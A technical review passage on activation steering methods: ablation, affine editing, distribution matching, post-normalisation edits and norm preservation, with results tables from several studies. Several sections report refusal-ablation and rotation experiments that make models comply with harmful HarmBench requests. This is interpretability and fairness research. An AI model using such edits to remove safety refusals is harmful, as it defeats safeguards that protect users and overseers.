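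Chen and colleagues observe that using a target angle collapses all activations onto one direction in the plane, regardless of the input. They think this works for a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal but is too crude for sycophancy.

Some of Dang and Ngo's figures fit the hypothesis. With all layers rotated, the offset formula scored higher on control than the target formula without a mask in all three models. The scores were 30.8% against 13.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 54.8% against 51.0% in Qwen2.5-3B, and 27.9% against 0% in Gemma-2-9B. They had tuned the target angle for this setting but not the offset, so tuning doesn't explain the difference. However, the gap in Qwen2.5-3B is only four answers, and the Gemma baseline is doubtful. A direct test would run both formulas on the same layers, tune each angle separately, and compare repetition where the two formulas give equal control.

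## Removing a direction instead of adding one

Directional ablation needs neither a coefficient nor an angle. It subtracts an activation's component along the steering direction and keeps everything else:

$$x' = x - \langle x, s\rangle s.$$

Vu and Nguyen credit the method to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who applied it to refusal. The formula works for any property that has a steering direction. If $s$ represents favourable sentiment, ablation sets every token's component along $s$ to zero.

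A token with norm 10 and a concept score of 0.1 has a component of 1 along $s$. Removing it leaves a norm of $\sqrt{100-1} = 9.95$. In general,

$$\lVert x'\rVert = \lVert x\rVert\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

so the norm falls by 0.5% at a score of 0.1, by 4.6% at 0.3 and by 20% at 0.6. By comparison, adding enough of $s$ to bring the first token to a score of 0.7 lengthens it by 39%. As long as scores are small, ablation leaves very little norm to restore.

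The ablated activation points the same way as one rotated to 90° in the per-token plane, so the next block receives the same input in both cases. Ablation turns the activation only slightly, by 17.5° even for a score of 0.3.

Ablating $s$ a second time at the same point has no effect, because nothing is left to remove. But later blocks can add a new component along $s$, so experimenters often repeat the ablation at every layer.

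### What ablation gives up

Ablation has no strength setting because it subtracts the whole component along $s$. A user could instead subtract a fraction of the component, or subtract it twice, which gives the Householder reflection described earlier. But no multiple changes a token that has no component along $s$. Subtracting twice also turns a component of −3 into 3, which strengthens the concept in tokens where the component was negative.

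Ablation also does not push the model toward the opposite behaviour. In Vu and Nguyen's refusal tests with the per-token plane, Qwen2.5-7B complied in 39.4% of its answers after ablation and 87.5% after tuned rotation, as scored by HarmBench. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 20.2% and 66.3%. Ablation amounts to a 90° rotation in that plane, so much of the gap probably arises because tuned rotation can turn past 90°.

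A third drawback is that ablation removes whatever else lies along $s$. If the favourable reviews used to compute $s$ were mostly of comedies, $s$ also carries some information about genre. Ablation sets every token's component along $s$ to zero, so later blocks can no longer use that part of the genre information. Adding a vector shifts all tokens equally along $s$, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

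Losing the concept itself can also be a problem. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, distinguish erasing a concept from steering away from it, and warn that a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might produce toxic text more often. Erasure is better suited to a property that should not affect the output at all, such as a job applicant's gender, than to one the output should avoid.

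### Why zero need not be neutral

Ablation assumes that a concept is absent when the activation's component along the concept's direction is zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) questions this because models usually show most behaviours to some degree, and because typical activations often lie far from the origin.

Suppose favourable reviews average 5 along $s$ at some layer and unfavourable ones average 3, so a neutral value would be about 4. Ablating $s$ to neutralise sentiment would instead move every token to 0, which is 3 units below the unfavourable average and possibly a value that later blocks seldom encounter.

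The remedy is to replace the component with a reference value instead of zero. Marshall and colleagues call their version affine concept editing, because an affine function is a linear one plus a constant. In the notation used here,

$$x' = x - \langle x, s\rangle s + \langle \mu_-, s\rangle s + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The first two terms perform ordinary ablation. The third moves the activation to the unfavourable group's average along $s$, and the last adds a dose. In the example, $\alpha = 0$ sets the component to 3, $\alpha = 0.5$ to 4 and $\alpha = 1$ to 5. The dose is in units of the distance between the groups, so it has the same meaning at every layer.

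The affine edit can also change the norm less than ablation does. An activation with norm 10 and a component of 5 along $s$ shrinks to norm 8.66 under ablation, but only to 9.54 if the affine edit moves that component to 4. But both edits give every token the same component along $s$, which erases the differences between tokens in that direction.

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in ten models, editing one layer near the middle of each. In Llama 3 8B, the same additive coefficient had different effects on different kinds of prompt, whereas the affine setting largely determined the behaviour across prompt types. Behaviour was most consistent at settings slightly below 0 or above 1, so the edit did not give complete control.

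Marshall and colleagues' most relevant result for coherence comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Plain ablation made it output strings of digits, symbols and word fragments. With the affine edit at a dose of 0, it wrote grammatical text. They concluded from the activations that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model. The evidence is a printed example and not a coherence score, but the two outputs clearly differ.

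### A test on hiring bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a larger test of affine editing in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models to screen CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. Instructions against bias worked in simple prompts. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

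One study computed a direction for race and another for gender in each of four open models, using a separate synthetic dataset. At every token and layer, it then set the activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps between groups typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was the applicant's college, even though the directions came from explicit signals.

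Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

In preliminary tests, setting the components to zero worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activation norms are exceptionally large. A large norm alone would not explain the failure, since ablation turns long and short activations with the same concept score by the same angle. Gemma-3's activations might also have a large constant component along these directions, which would put zero far from the component's normal values.

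They also divided each entry of the difference between means by that entry's standard deviation before computing the direction, which reduced the loss on MMLU in Gemma-3. Part of the benefit in that model may therefore come from a better direction rather than from the reference value. The task required yes-or-no decisions, sometimes with brief reasoning, so the results give little evidence about fluency in long texts.

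### Matching more than the average

Ablation along the difference between two group means makes those means equal. Singh and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work, which says that no linear classifier can recover the concept better than chance if and only if the means are equal. The groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations spread, and a nonlinear network may use those differences.

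Singh and colleagues looked for the smallest change that moves one group onto the other. If only the means have to match, the answer is to add the raw difference between them to the source group's activations, which gives additive steering a theoretical justification. If the covariances (which describe the spread in every direction) have to match too, the edit becomes

$$x' = \mu_+ + W(x - \mu_-), \qquad W = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_-^{-1/2},$$

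where $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target groups.

They tested these edits on short biographies, using a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a single activation. They measured bias as the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly. With activations from Llama 2 7B, the gap was 0.143 without an edit. LEACE, an affine erasure method that leaves the overall mean in place, reduced it to 0.133, and matching the means reduced it to 0.139. Matching the covariances as well reduced it to 0.085, while accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.3%. In GPT-2, LEACE alone reduced the gap from 0.168 to 0.093.

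In the toxicity experiment, matching the means reduced GPT-2 Large's rate of toxic output from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances too reduced it to 9%. The text became less fluent, with perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL rising from 24.7 to 28.0 for the first edit and to 30.7 for the second. DExperts, which needs more compute, did better on both measures, with 2% toxic output and a perplexity of 27.2.

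### Coherence and control together

*Selective Steering* reports the broadest figures for plain ablation, from its refusal tests. Control and repetition mean the same as in the rotation results above. The GSM8K and TruthfulQA columns show scores out of 100, with an arrow from the unsteered model's score to the ablated model's.

| Model | Control | Repetition | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
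| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.8% | 4.2% | 43 → 40 | 21 → 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 3.2% | 80 → 75 | 57 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 1.8% | 85 → 86 | 56 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.0% | 5.1% | 78 → 76 | 49 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.9% | 2.2% | 88 → 82 | 60 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 1.6% | 93 → 92 | 63 → 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.0% | 1.4% | 70 → 65 | 55 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.5% | 0.2% | 93 → 94 | 74 → 74 |

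Ablation did little visible damage in any model. Repetition stayed at about 5% or below, and no model lost more than six questions on either benchmark. But selective rotation scored 25 to 58 points higher than ablation on control in every model.

Ablation caused far less repetition in Gemma-2-9B than either kind of rotation did, but this model also had the lowest control score. Only 7.7% of its answers contained a stock refusal phrase, so most neither complied nor refused in the usual words, though the model may have declined in other ways. Its fluent text is weak evidence for ablation as a steering method, because the edit largely failed to produce the intended behaviour.

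Ablation and standard rotation can be compared more fairly on Qwen2.5-3B, where their control scores were almost the same (52.9% and 51.0%). Standard rotation's GSM8K score dropped to zero, while ablation's was 82. Selective rotation did better still, with a control score of 84.6% and no loss on GSM8K. Its repetition rate was about as low as ablation's, although its rate is an average over all angles and ablation's comes from a single setting.

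### Why ablation's scores differ between papers

The control scores for ablation are much lower in Vu and Nguyen's experiments than in *Selective Steering*, even though both used the HarmBench classifier and 104 requests from the same dataset.

| Model | Vu and Nguyen | *Selective Steering* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
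| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 11.5% |

The choice of evaluator can't explain these gaps, but it matters when comparing results across papers. For the same ablated answers from Qwen2.5-3B, *Selective Steering* reports 43% with a general language model as judge, 53% with HarmBench and 64% with PolyGuard.

The direction is a more likely cause. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that tuning their direction by hand might work better than selecting it automatically. Ablation is especially sensitive to errors in the direction. If the chosen direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true difference between the group means at some layer, ablating it leaves 60% of the distance between those means. Even at a cosine of 0.95, 31% remains. The same error affects addition much less, since a push along a direction with a cosine of 0.8 still moves the activation 80% as far along the true one.

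Small differences in where a direction is ablated could also change the result considerably. Ablating it at a single layer lets later blocks write the component back, and ablating it from a block's input leaves the component in the residual stream, where other blocks can still read it.

One of the low scores may not reflect a working edit. For Llama-3.1-8B, Vu and Nguyen report identical results with ablation and without steering on all three of their measures, including a refusal-phrase rate of 92.3%. Either the chosen direction had almost no influence in that model or the edit did not take effect.

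## Steering after the normalisation layer

Any of these edits can go in one of two places. Most methods change the residual stream, but Angular Steering changes the normaliser's output, which only the next attention or MLP block reads. With addition as the edit, the two options are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{residual stream:}\quad & x + \alpha s + \text{Block}(\text{RMSNorm}(x + \alpha s)),\\ \text{after the normaliser:}\quad & x + \text{Block}(\text{RMSNorm}(x) + \alpha s).\end{aligned}$$

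A steering vector $s$ added to the residual stream is carried forward to every later block. If $s$ is added after the normalisation layer instead, it directly affects only one block, and later blocks receive only the resulting change in that block's output. Steering the whole model this way means repeating the edit at each block. If a block's weights barely respond to $s$, the edit has almost no effect there, whereas the same vector in the residual stream could still affect other blocks.

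This edit has the advantage of not changing what the stream stores. If $s$ represents favourable sentiment, a block processing a film review receives a more favourable representation of each token, but the stream keeps the original.

### An added vector keeps its full length

When a steering vector is added to the residual stream, the normaliser rescales it together with the activation. Adding the vector after the normaliser avoids this rescaling, so it enters the block at its original scale.

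Suppose activations have 4,096 entries and all the learned gains are 1, so every normalised activation has length 64. A user adds a vector of length 5 to two tokens, one of norm 10 and one of norm 100, each with a concept score of 0.1. If the edit comes before the normaliser, the vector reaches the block with length 27.5 for the first token and 3.2 for the second. If it comes after, the length is 5 for both tokens, and both concept scores rise to 0.18. The user therefore no longer has to adjust the coefficient for the growth of the stream's norm with depth, but still has to adjust it for the learned gains, which *LayerRoPE* found grow from layer to layer.

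The drawback is that the block's input can grow without limit as the coefficient increases. With $\alpha = 500$, the input has length 64 if the edit comes before the normaliser, but about 510 if it comes after. The bound that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved on later blocks' outputs therefore doesn't cover edits made after the normaliser.

The MLP can amplify the problem. Adila and colleagues write the gated MLP as

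$$\text{MLP}(z) = W_d\left(\phi(W_g z)\odot W_u z\right),$$

where $z$ is the input, the $W$s are weight matrices and $\phi$ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The formula multiplies two quantities that both grow with $z$. At large $\alpha$, doubling the coefficient can therefore make the MLP's update four times as long.

### What happens to attention

An attention head multiplies each normalised activation by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head scores every token $j$ that $i$ can attend to by taking the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and dividing it by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

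Write $q_i$ and $k_j$ for the unsteered query and key, and $q_s$ and $k_s$ for what the query and key matrices produce from $s$ itself. Adding $\alpha s$ to every token's normalised activation changes the dot product to

$$(q_i + \alpha q_s)\cdot(k_j + \alpha k_s) = q_i\cdot k_j + \alpha\, q_i\cdot k_s + \alpha\, q_s\cdot k_j + \alpha^2\, q_s\cdot k_s.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between one query's scores for different keys. The terms $\alpha\,q_i\cdot k_s$ and $\alpha^2 q_s\cdot k_s$ are the same for every key, so they cancel. The remaining term, $\alpha\,q_s\cdot k_j$, favours keys that align with $q_s$ by an amount that is the same for every query and proportional to $\alpha$.

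For example, suppose that for one token in a film review, the attention score for the film's title is 2 points higher than the score for a comma, and steering raises the comma's score relative to the title's by 0.1 points per unit of $\alpha$. If the token can attend only to these two, the title gets 88% of the attention before steering, 73% at $\alpha = 10$, 50% at $\alpha = 20$ and 12% at $\alpha = 40$. As $\alpha$ grows further, every query in the head attends to whichever available key aligns best with $q_s$, regardless of what the query was before steering.

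Steering adds the same vector, $\alpha v_s$, to each value, and the attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output shifts by exactly $\alpha v_s$. Steering an attention block's input therefore also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, although its direction depends on the block's weights. At large $\alpha$, this vector increases the stream's norm and makes later updates relatively smaller, as ordinary addition does.

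*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same effects for an edit made directly to the queries, keys and values. The paper describes steering the attention input as a strong but underused baseline. That baseline is limited because one coefficient sets both the change in attention and the shift in the values. The paper's method uses separate coefficients for the query and value edits, and achieved the best result in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

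In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how steering only the queries redirects attention. In ordinary benchmark tasks, with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less important ones, and the effect grew with steering strength.

They then removed the parts of the steering vector that distinguish between keys. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation among keys largely eliminated the gain in truthfulness, while accuracy on other tasks recovered. So the preference for certain keys seems to produce much of the intended effect as well as the damage. Their final method blocks only shifts from important tokens to unimportant ones. It kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the loss of accuracy on other tasks by a factor of five to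 seven.

These results apply only partly to steering after the normaliser, because such steering also changes the keys and values. They concern reasoning and retrieval more than fluency, though a model that attends poorly to important tokens could plausibly write incoherent text.

### Why the squared term survives

The cancellation above ignores the position of the tokens. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content:

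$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. All four terms of the expansion acquire this rotation, so none of them is automatically the same for every key.

| Term | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| $q_i\cdot k_j$ | original score | original score |
| $\alpha\,q_i\cdot k_s$ | cancels | favours some distances, depending on the query |
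| $\alpha\,q_s\cdot k_j$ | favours some keys | favours some keys, depending on distance |
| $\alpha^2 q_s\cdot k_s$ | cancels | favours the same distances for every query |

The squared term matters most at high strength. Suppose a head has two coordinates, rotary encoding turns them by one radian per position, and $q_s$ and $k_s$ are both the unit vector along the first axis. The squared term is then $\alpha^2\cos(j-i)$, which is $1.42\alpha^2$ larger for the current token than for the one two places back. If we ignore the constant that divides the scores, this difference multiplies the ratio of the current token's attention weight to the earlier token's by about 4 at $\alpha = 1$ and by almost 290 at $\alpha = 2$.

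Real heads have many pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds. In the slowest pairs the angle barely changes over a short text, so the squared term nearly cancels there. The effect of the squared term in a given head depends on which pairs $q_s$ and $k_s$ occupy.

Torop and colleagues leave out rotary encoding for simplicity and say that their argument extends to it with minor modifications. Their result that steering the keys has no effect also holds with rotary encoding if the vector is added after the keys are rotated. But an edit to the normaliser's output comes before that rotation, so its effect on the keys doesn't cancel.

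### How preserving the norm limits the scores

An edit that preserves the norm of the normaliser's output prevents this unlimited growth. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the normalised activations of two tokens, their steered query and key satisfy

$$|q_i'\cdot k_j'| \le \lVert W_Q\rVert\,\lVert W_K\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert W_Q\rVert$ and $\lVert W_K\rVert$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the steering coefficient or angle, and rotary encoding doesn't change it because rotations preserve length. Keeping the input's length fixed also limits the MLP's update.

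The limit can be far above the scores that normally occur, so it prevents runaway growth but still allows large changes in attention. Without rotary encoding, the squared term cancels under addition, but its counterpart under rotation to a target angle does not. Rotation gives token $j$ a component of length $\lVert p_j\rVert$ along the target, where $p_j$ is the part of $z_j$ in the rotation plane. The counterpart is therefore a constant times $\lVert p_i\rVert\lVert p_j\rVert$, and this product varies from key to key. Tokens with a larger in-plane part may attract more or less attention for that reason alone.

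### What the learned gain changes

Rotating the normaliser's output preserves its length, but because of the learned gain, the normaliser might never produce a vector of that length in the new direction.

For example, in a model with two-dimensional activations and gains of 2 and 0.5, the normalised vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$, with norm 2.06. The table compares the results of rotating the vector onto each axis before and after applying the gains.

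| Rotation onto | Before the gain | After the gain |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (2.83, 0) | (2.06, 0) |
| Second axis | (0, 0.71) | (0, 2.06) |

Rotating before the gain gives the same vector the normaliser would output for an activation pointing along that axis. Rotating after the gain gives a vector that is too short on the first axis and almost three times too long on the second. The block then receives an input that no activation could have produced without steering, even though the edit preserved the norm.

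The gain also changes angles. It turns the vector $(1, 1)$, which lies 45° from the first axis, into $(2, 0.5)$, which lies 14° from it. An offset angle of 10° therefore covers about 22% of the angle to the first axis before the gain and about 71% afterwards.

The gain also changes the effect of adding a vector. With gains of 2 and 0.5, adding $(1, 1)$ after the gain has the same effect as adding $(0.5, 2)$ before it. A method that uses one direction at every block, as Angular Steering does, therefore makes a different edit in each block if the blocks' gains differ. These differences mostly disappear when all the gains within a block are similar.

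An implementation could avoid the mismatch by dividing the normaliser's output by the gain, rotating the result and multiplying by the gain again. It would also need to compute the steering direction and plane from activations without the gain. The block would then receive the same input as if the residual stream had been rotated, but the stream would stay unedited.

### Models with extra normalisers

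Some models also normalise at other points. Gemma 2 has an extra normaliser after each block, which limits the length of the block's update however large a vector is added to the block's input. The vector can still determine the update's direction. As $\alpha$ grows, the fixed shift in the attention block's output dominates the rest of the content, and the output normaliser shrinks both.

In models with a normaliser both before and after each block, "after the normaliser" can refer to either one. Editing the output of the first changes the block's input, while editing the output of the second changes the residual stream directly.

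Other models normalise the queries and keys inside each head, which limits the attention scores whatever the norm of the head's input. At very large $\alpha$, every query converges on the direction of $q_s$ and every key on the direction of $k_s$, so the content of the tokens no longer affects the scores. The head then spreads its attention evenly, apart from the preferences for distance that rotary encoding creates. Without this normalisation, strong steering tends to concentrate attention on one key. The values usually stay unnormalised, so the shift of $\alpha v_s$ still grows with $\alpha$ without limit.

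### Why researchers chose normalised activations

Vu and Nguyen recommend normalised activations partly because of earlier work by von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. Von Rütte and colleagues trained linear probes to detect concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity in the activations of four Llama 2 and Mistral models, then used the probes' directions for steering.

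Von Rütte and colleagues chose the normaliser's output because early experiments showed "marginally better detection accuracy", but they give no figures for the difference. One plausible reason is that normalising gives every token equal weight in a group's average. In the residual stream, an activation of norm 100 contributes ten times as much to that average as one of norm 10.

Their results show that better detection doesn't guarantee better steering. Logistic regression was generally the most accurate type of probe, but the difference of means changed the concept more relative to the rise in perplexity, on average, in three of the four models. Across all their probes, higher detection accuracy clearly correlated with better steering only for truthfulness. A small gain in detection is therefore weak evidence that steering at the same site will work better.

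They also found it important to keep the norm constant during steering, and rescaled each edited activation to its original length. Strong steering still produced gibberish. The logarithm of perplexity rose roughly with the square of the steering coefficient. The best results usually came from editing 16 to 24 of the 32 layers.

Vu and Nguyen's second argument is that the normaliser makes any earlier edit effectively norm-preserving, so direction matters more than length. This is a good reason to think of steering as rotation, but not to edit after the normaliser, because the normaliser then no longer corrects the length and the edit has to preserve it.

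### The layer-24 experiment

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a normaliser can interfere with steering. The researchers trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. In each run they trained one vector, which was added to the output of one layer, and left the model's weights unchanged.

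In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the 28 layers (numbered from 0) gave large gains, but layers 23 and 24 did much worse than their neighbours. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, both when the model sampled each token from its predicted probabilities and when it always chose the most likely token.

| Steered layer | Sampling | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 24.8% |
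| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Placing the vector just after layer 25's input normaliser largely restored performance. They conclude that this normaliser had limited the vector's effect.

It is unclear why training couldn't compensate with a longer vector. The normaliser may have shrunk the vector so much that only a very long one would have affected the attention block, and a vector that long would also have stayed in the stream and disturbed later blocks. Training may also have ended before the vector grew long enough, or the normaliser's gain may have been small in the directions that mattered.

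The finding may not generalise. In the same model, vectors at most other layers also passed through a normaliser and worked well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no comparable drop at any pair of middle or late layers. Sinii and colleagues also trained a separate vector for each site, so the experiment shows where a useful vector could be learned but doesn't test the effect of moving the same vector between sites.

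They did move a vector in another experiment, to trace how the final layer used a vector trained for the layer before it. They inserted it after the final layer's input normaliser, into the queries, keys or values of one head at a time. In Qwen, adding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head closed the gap to the vector's full effect. This fits the algebra, because an edit to the values adds a fixed vector to the stream whatever the attention weights are. In Llama, no single projection had the same effect.

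### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to apply the same edit just before and just after a normaliser with everything else fixed. Torop and colleagues treat attention inputs and layer outputs as separate sites, but they compute a new steering vector for each. The sites also differ in whether the vector stays in the residual stream. A cleaner test would make the pre-normaliser edit on a temporary copy of the stream, so that only one block reads it, as with an edit after the normaliser.

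Some evidence favours steering the residual stream. Torop and colleagues cite tests by Im and Li in which steering the stream was generally more effective than steering the outputs of attention and MLP blocks before they were added to it. Adila and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for trained edits meant to imitate fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights. They show that changing an MLP's input cannot reproduce every change to its weights, even for small edits. Editing the MLP's output also misses the attention block's contribution and the content already in the stream. In a Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the whole layer's output.

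Their edits to the residual stream came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters. But they edited every layer and mainly measured accuracy on reasoning tasks. They acknowledge that the results don't fully separate the choice of site from the way they applied the edit. The theory also assumes small changes, so it gives little guidance about which site keeps text coherent under strong steering.

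## Whether the norm should be preserved exactly

Rescaling and rotation both assume that a steered activation should keep its original norm. The ten-point gain that You and colleagues reported isn't a clean test of this assumption, because their comparison also changed other things. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied norm and angle separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* and found that, at high concept scores, models predicted text worse when the edit kept the norm exactly than when it let the norm grow.

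### Six edits in one plane

All six edits in the study move an activation $x$ within the per-token plane, which contains $x$ and the steering direction $s$. They differ in whether they keep the norm and whether they bring every token to the same concept score.

| Edit | Abbreviation in the study | Keeps the norm | Same score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | CAA | no | no |
| Addition, then rescaling | CAA-r | yes | no |
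| Matched addition | CAA-m | no | yes |
| Rotation to a target score | S | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | AS | yes | no |
| Rotation with a norm factor | SN | no | yes |

Rotation by a fixed angle turns every token by the same amount, unless it reaches $s$ first. A 45° turn raises one token's score from 0.1 to 0.77 and another's from −0.3 to 0.46.

The last edit rotates an activation of norm $r$ to the target score $\gamma$ and then multiplies it by a norm factor $\beta$:

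$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right),$$

where $v$ is again the unit vector at right angles to $s$. With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary rotation. Matched addition has the same form, but its factor depends on the token's starting score.

Aparin and Gaintseva ran their experiments on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: four from the Llama 3 family, two from Qwen2.5, and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, they edited the residual stream at every token, at one layer three quarters of the way through the network. They computed each steering direction as a difference of means over 256 pairs of positive and negative texts.

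The concepts came from four datasets. Truthfulness was measured by multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) on TruthfulQA. Sentiment was measured by the share of favourable continuations on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews. Toxicity was measured by the share of continuations on CivilComments that a classifier rated harmless. The target scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the norm factors were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. For edits that don't fix each token's score, a search found the strength that brought the average score to the target.

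The study measured damage by the ratio of the steered model's perplexity to the unsteered model's on 200 Wikipedia passages, and by the steered model's accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. It used one random seed and two ways of splitting the data between computing directions and testing. That design should give 56 results per setting, but the tables count 70, so the exact number of runs is unclear.

### Probes for direction and norm

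If a concept were partly stored in an activation's norm, an edit that kept the norm constant would limit control over that concept. To check this, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on three inputs: the raw activation, the activation divided by its norm, and the norm alone. The table shows the probes' accuracies, averaged over the four datasets, and the coefficient of variation of the norm at the steered layer, measured at the last token of a prompt.

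| Model | Norm variation | Raw | Normalised | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
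| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |

Dividing by the norm changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points for any model and dataset. Accuracy from the norm alone was between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the direction carried nearly all the information about these concepts that a linear probe could use.

This result is unsurprising. Normalisers discard the norm, so encoding a concept there would have little benefit. The probes only measure whether the norm distinguishes one kind of text from another, so they can't show whether it matters for fluency.

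Gemma is the most informative case because its norms vary the most. At the steered layer, the variation ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, while no Llama or Qwen model exceeded 15% on any of the ten text collections. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's variation to the extra normaliser that Gemma 2 applies after each block. Gemma's norms still carried no information about the concepts. Its probes were the least accurate on raw activations, at 58% on TruthfulQA, which suggests that its steering directions were poor.

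Rotation doesn't need all activations to have the same norm, because it restores each token's activation to its original norm. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that activations do not lie close to a sphere in general. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which proposes a steering method that works on the unit sphere, warns that this geometry may not suit every architecture or layer. The steering results challenge norm preservation more strongly than these geometric concerns do.

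### Results at matched concept scores

The first comparison covered the three edits that use one strength for all tokens. Rescaling made little difference to plain addition, though Aparin and Gaintseva say in a blog post about the study that it made text quality worse. Rotation by a fixed angle gave similar task gains at moderate scores, but at high scores its perplexity rose far above that of rescaled addition. Rotation and rescaled addition both keep the norm, so keeping it could not have been enough to protect the model.

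The methods differ in how far they turn each token. The damage may come from turning the first token of a prompt, whose norm in Llama and Qwen models is far larger than that of other tokens. A coefficient of 8.75 turns a typical token of norm 10 by about 39 degrees but a token of norm 1,000 by only half a degree, whereas rotation by a fixed angle turns both equally far. Many attention heads send spare attention to the first token, so turning it may disrupt those heads throughout the text. Repeating the comparison with the first token unedited would test this.

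The second comparison was between rotation to a target score and matched addition, which differ only in norm. They performed about equally at low target scores. At high target scores, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. Its task scores were about the same on average but varied more between models and datasets. Aparin and Gaintseva plot these results but give no table of values for matched addition.

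Of all the edits, matched addition best combined strong control with low perplexity. Rotation to a target score achieved the highest task score, at a target of 0.5. The choice between them therefore depends on how much damage to the text a user can accept for a little more control.

### The norm-factor experiment

Aparin and Gaintseva held the target score fixed and varied only $\beta$ to isolate the effect of the norm. The table gives average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and then the average change in task score in percentage points.

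| Target score | Perplexity: β = 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Task: β = 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.5 | +6.0 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +4.8 |

Raising the norm by 20% ($\beta = 1.2$) gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 results, and at a target of 0.7 it reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The task score changed by at most 2.5 points across norm factors. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability.

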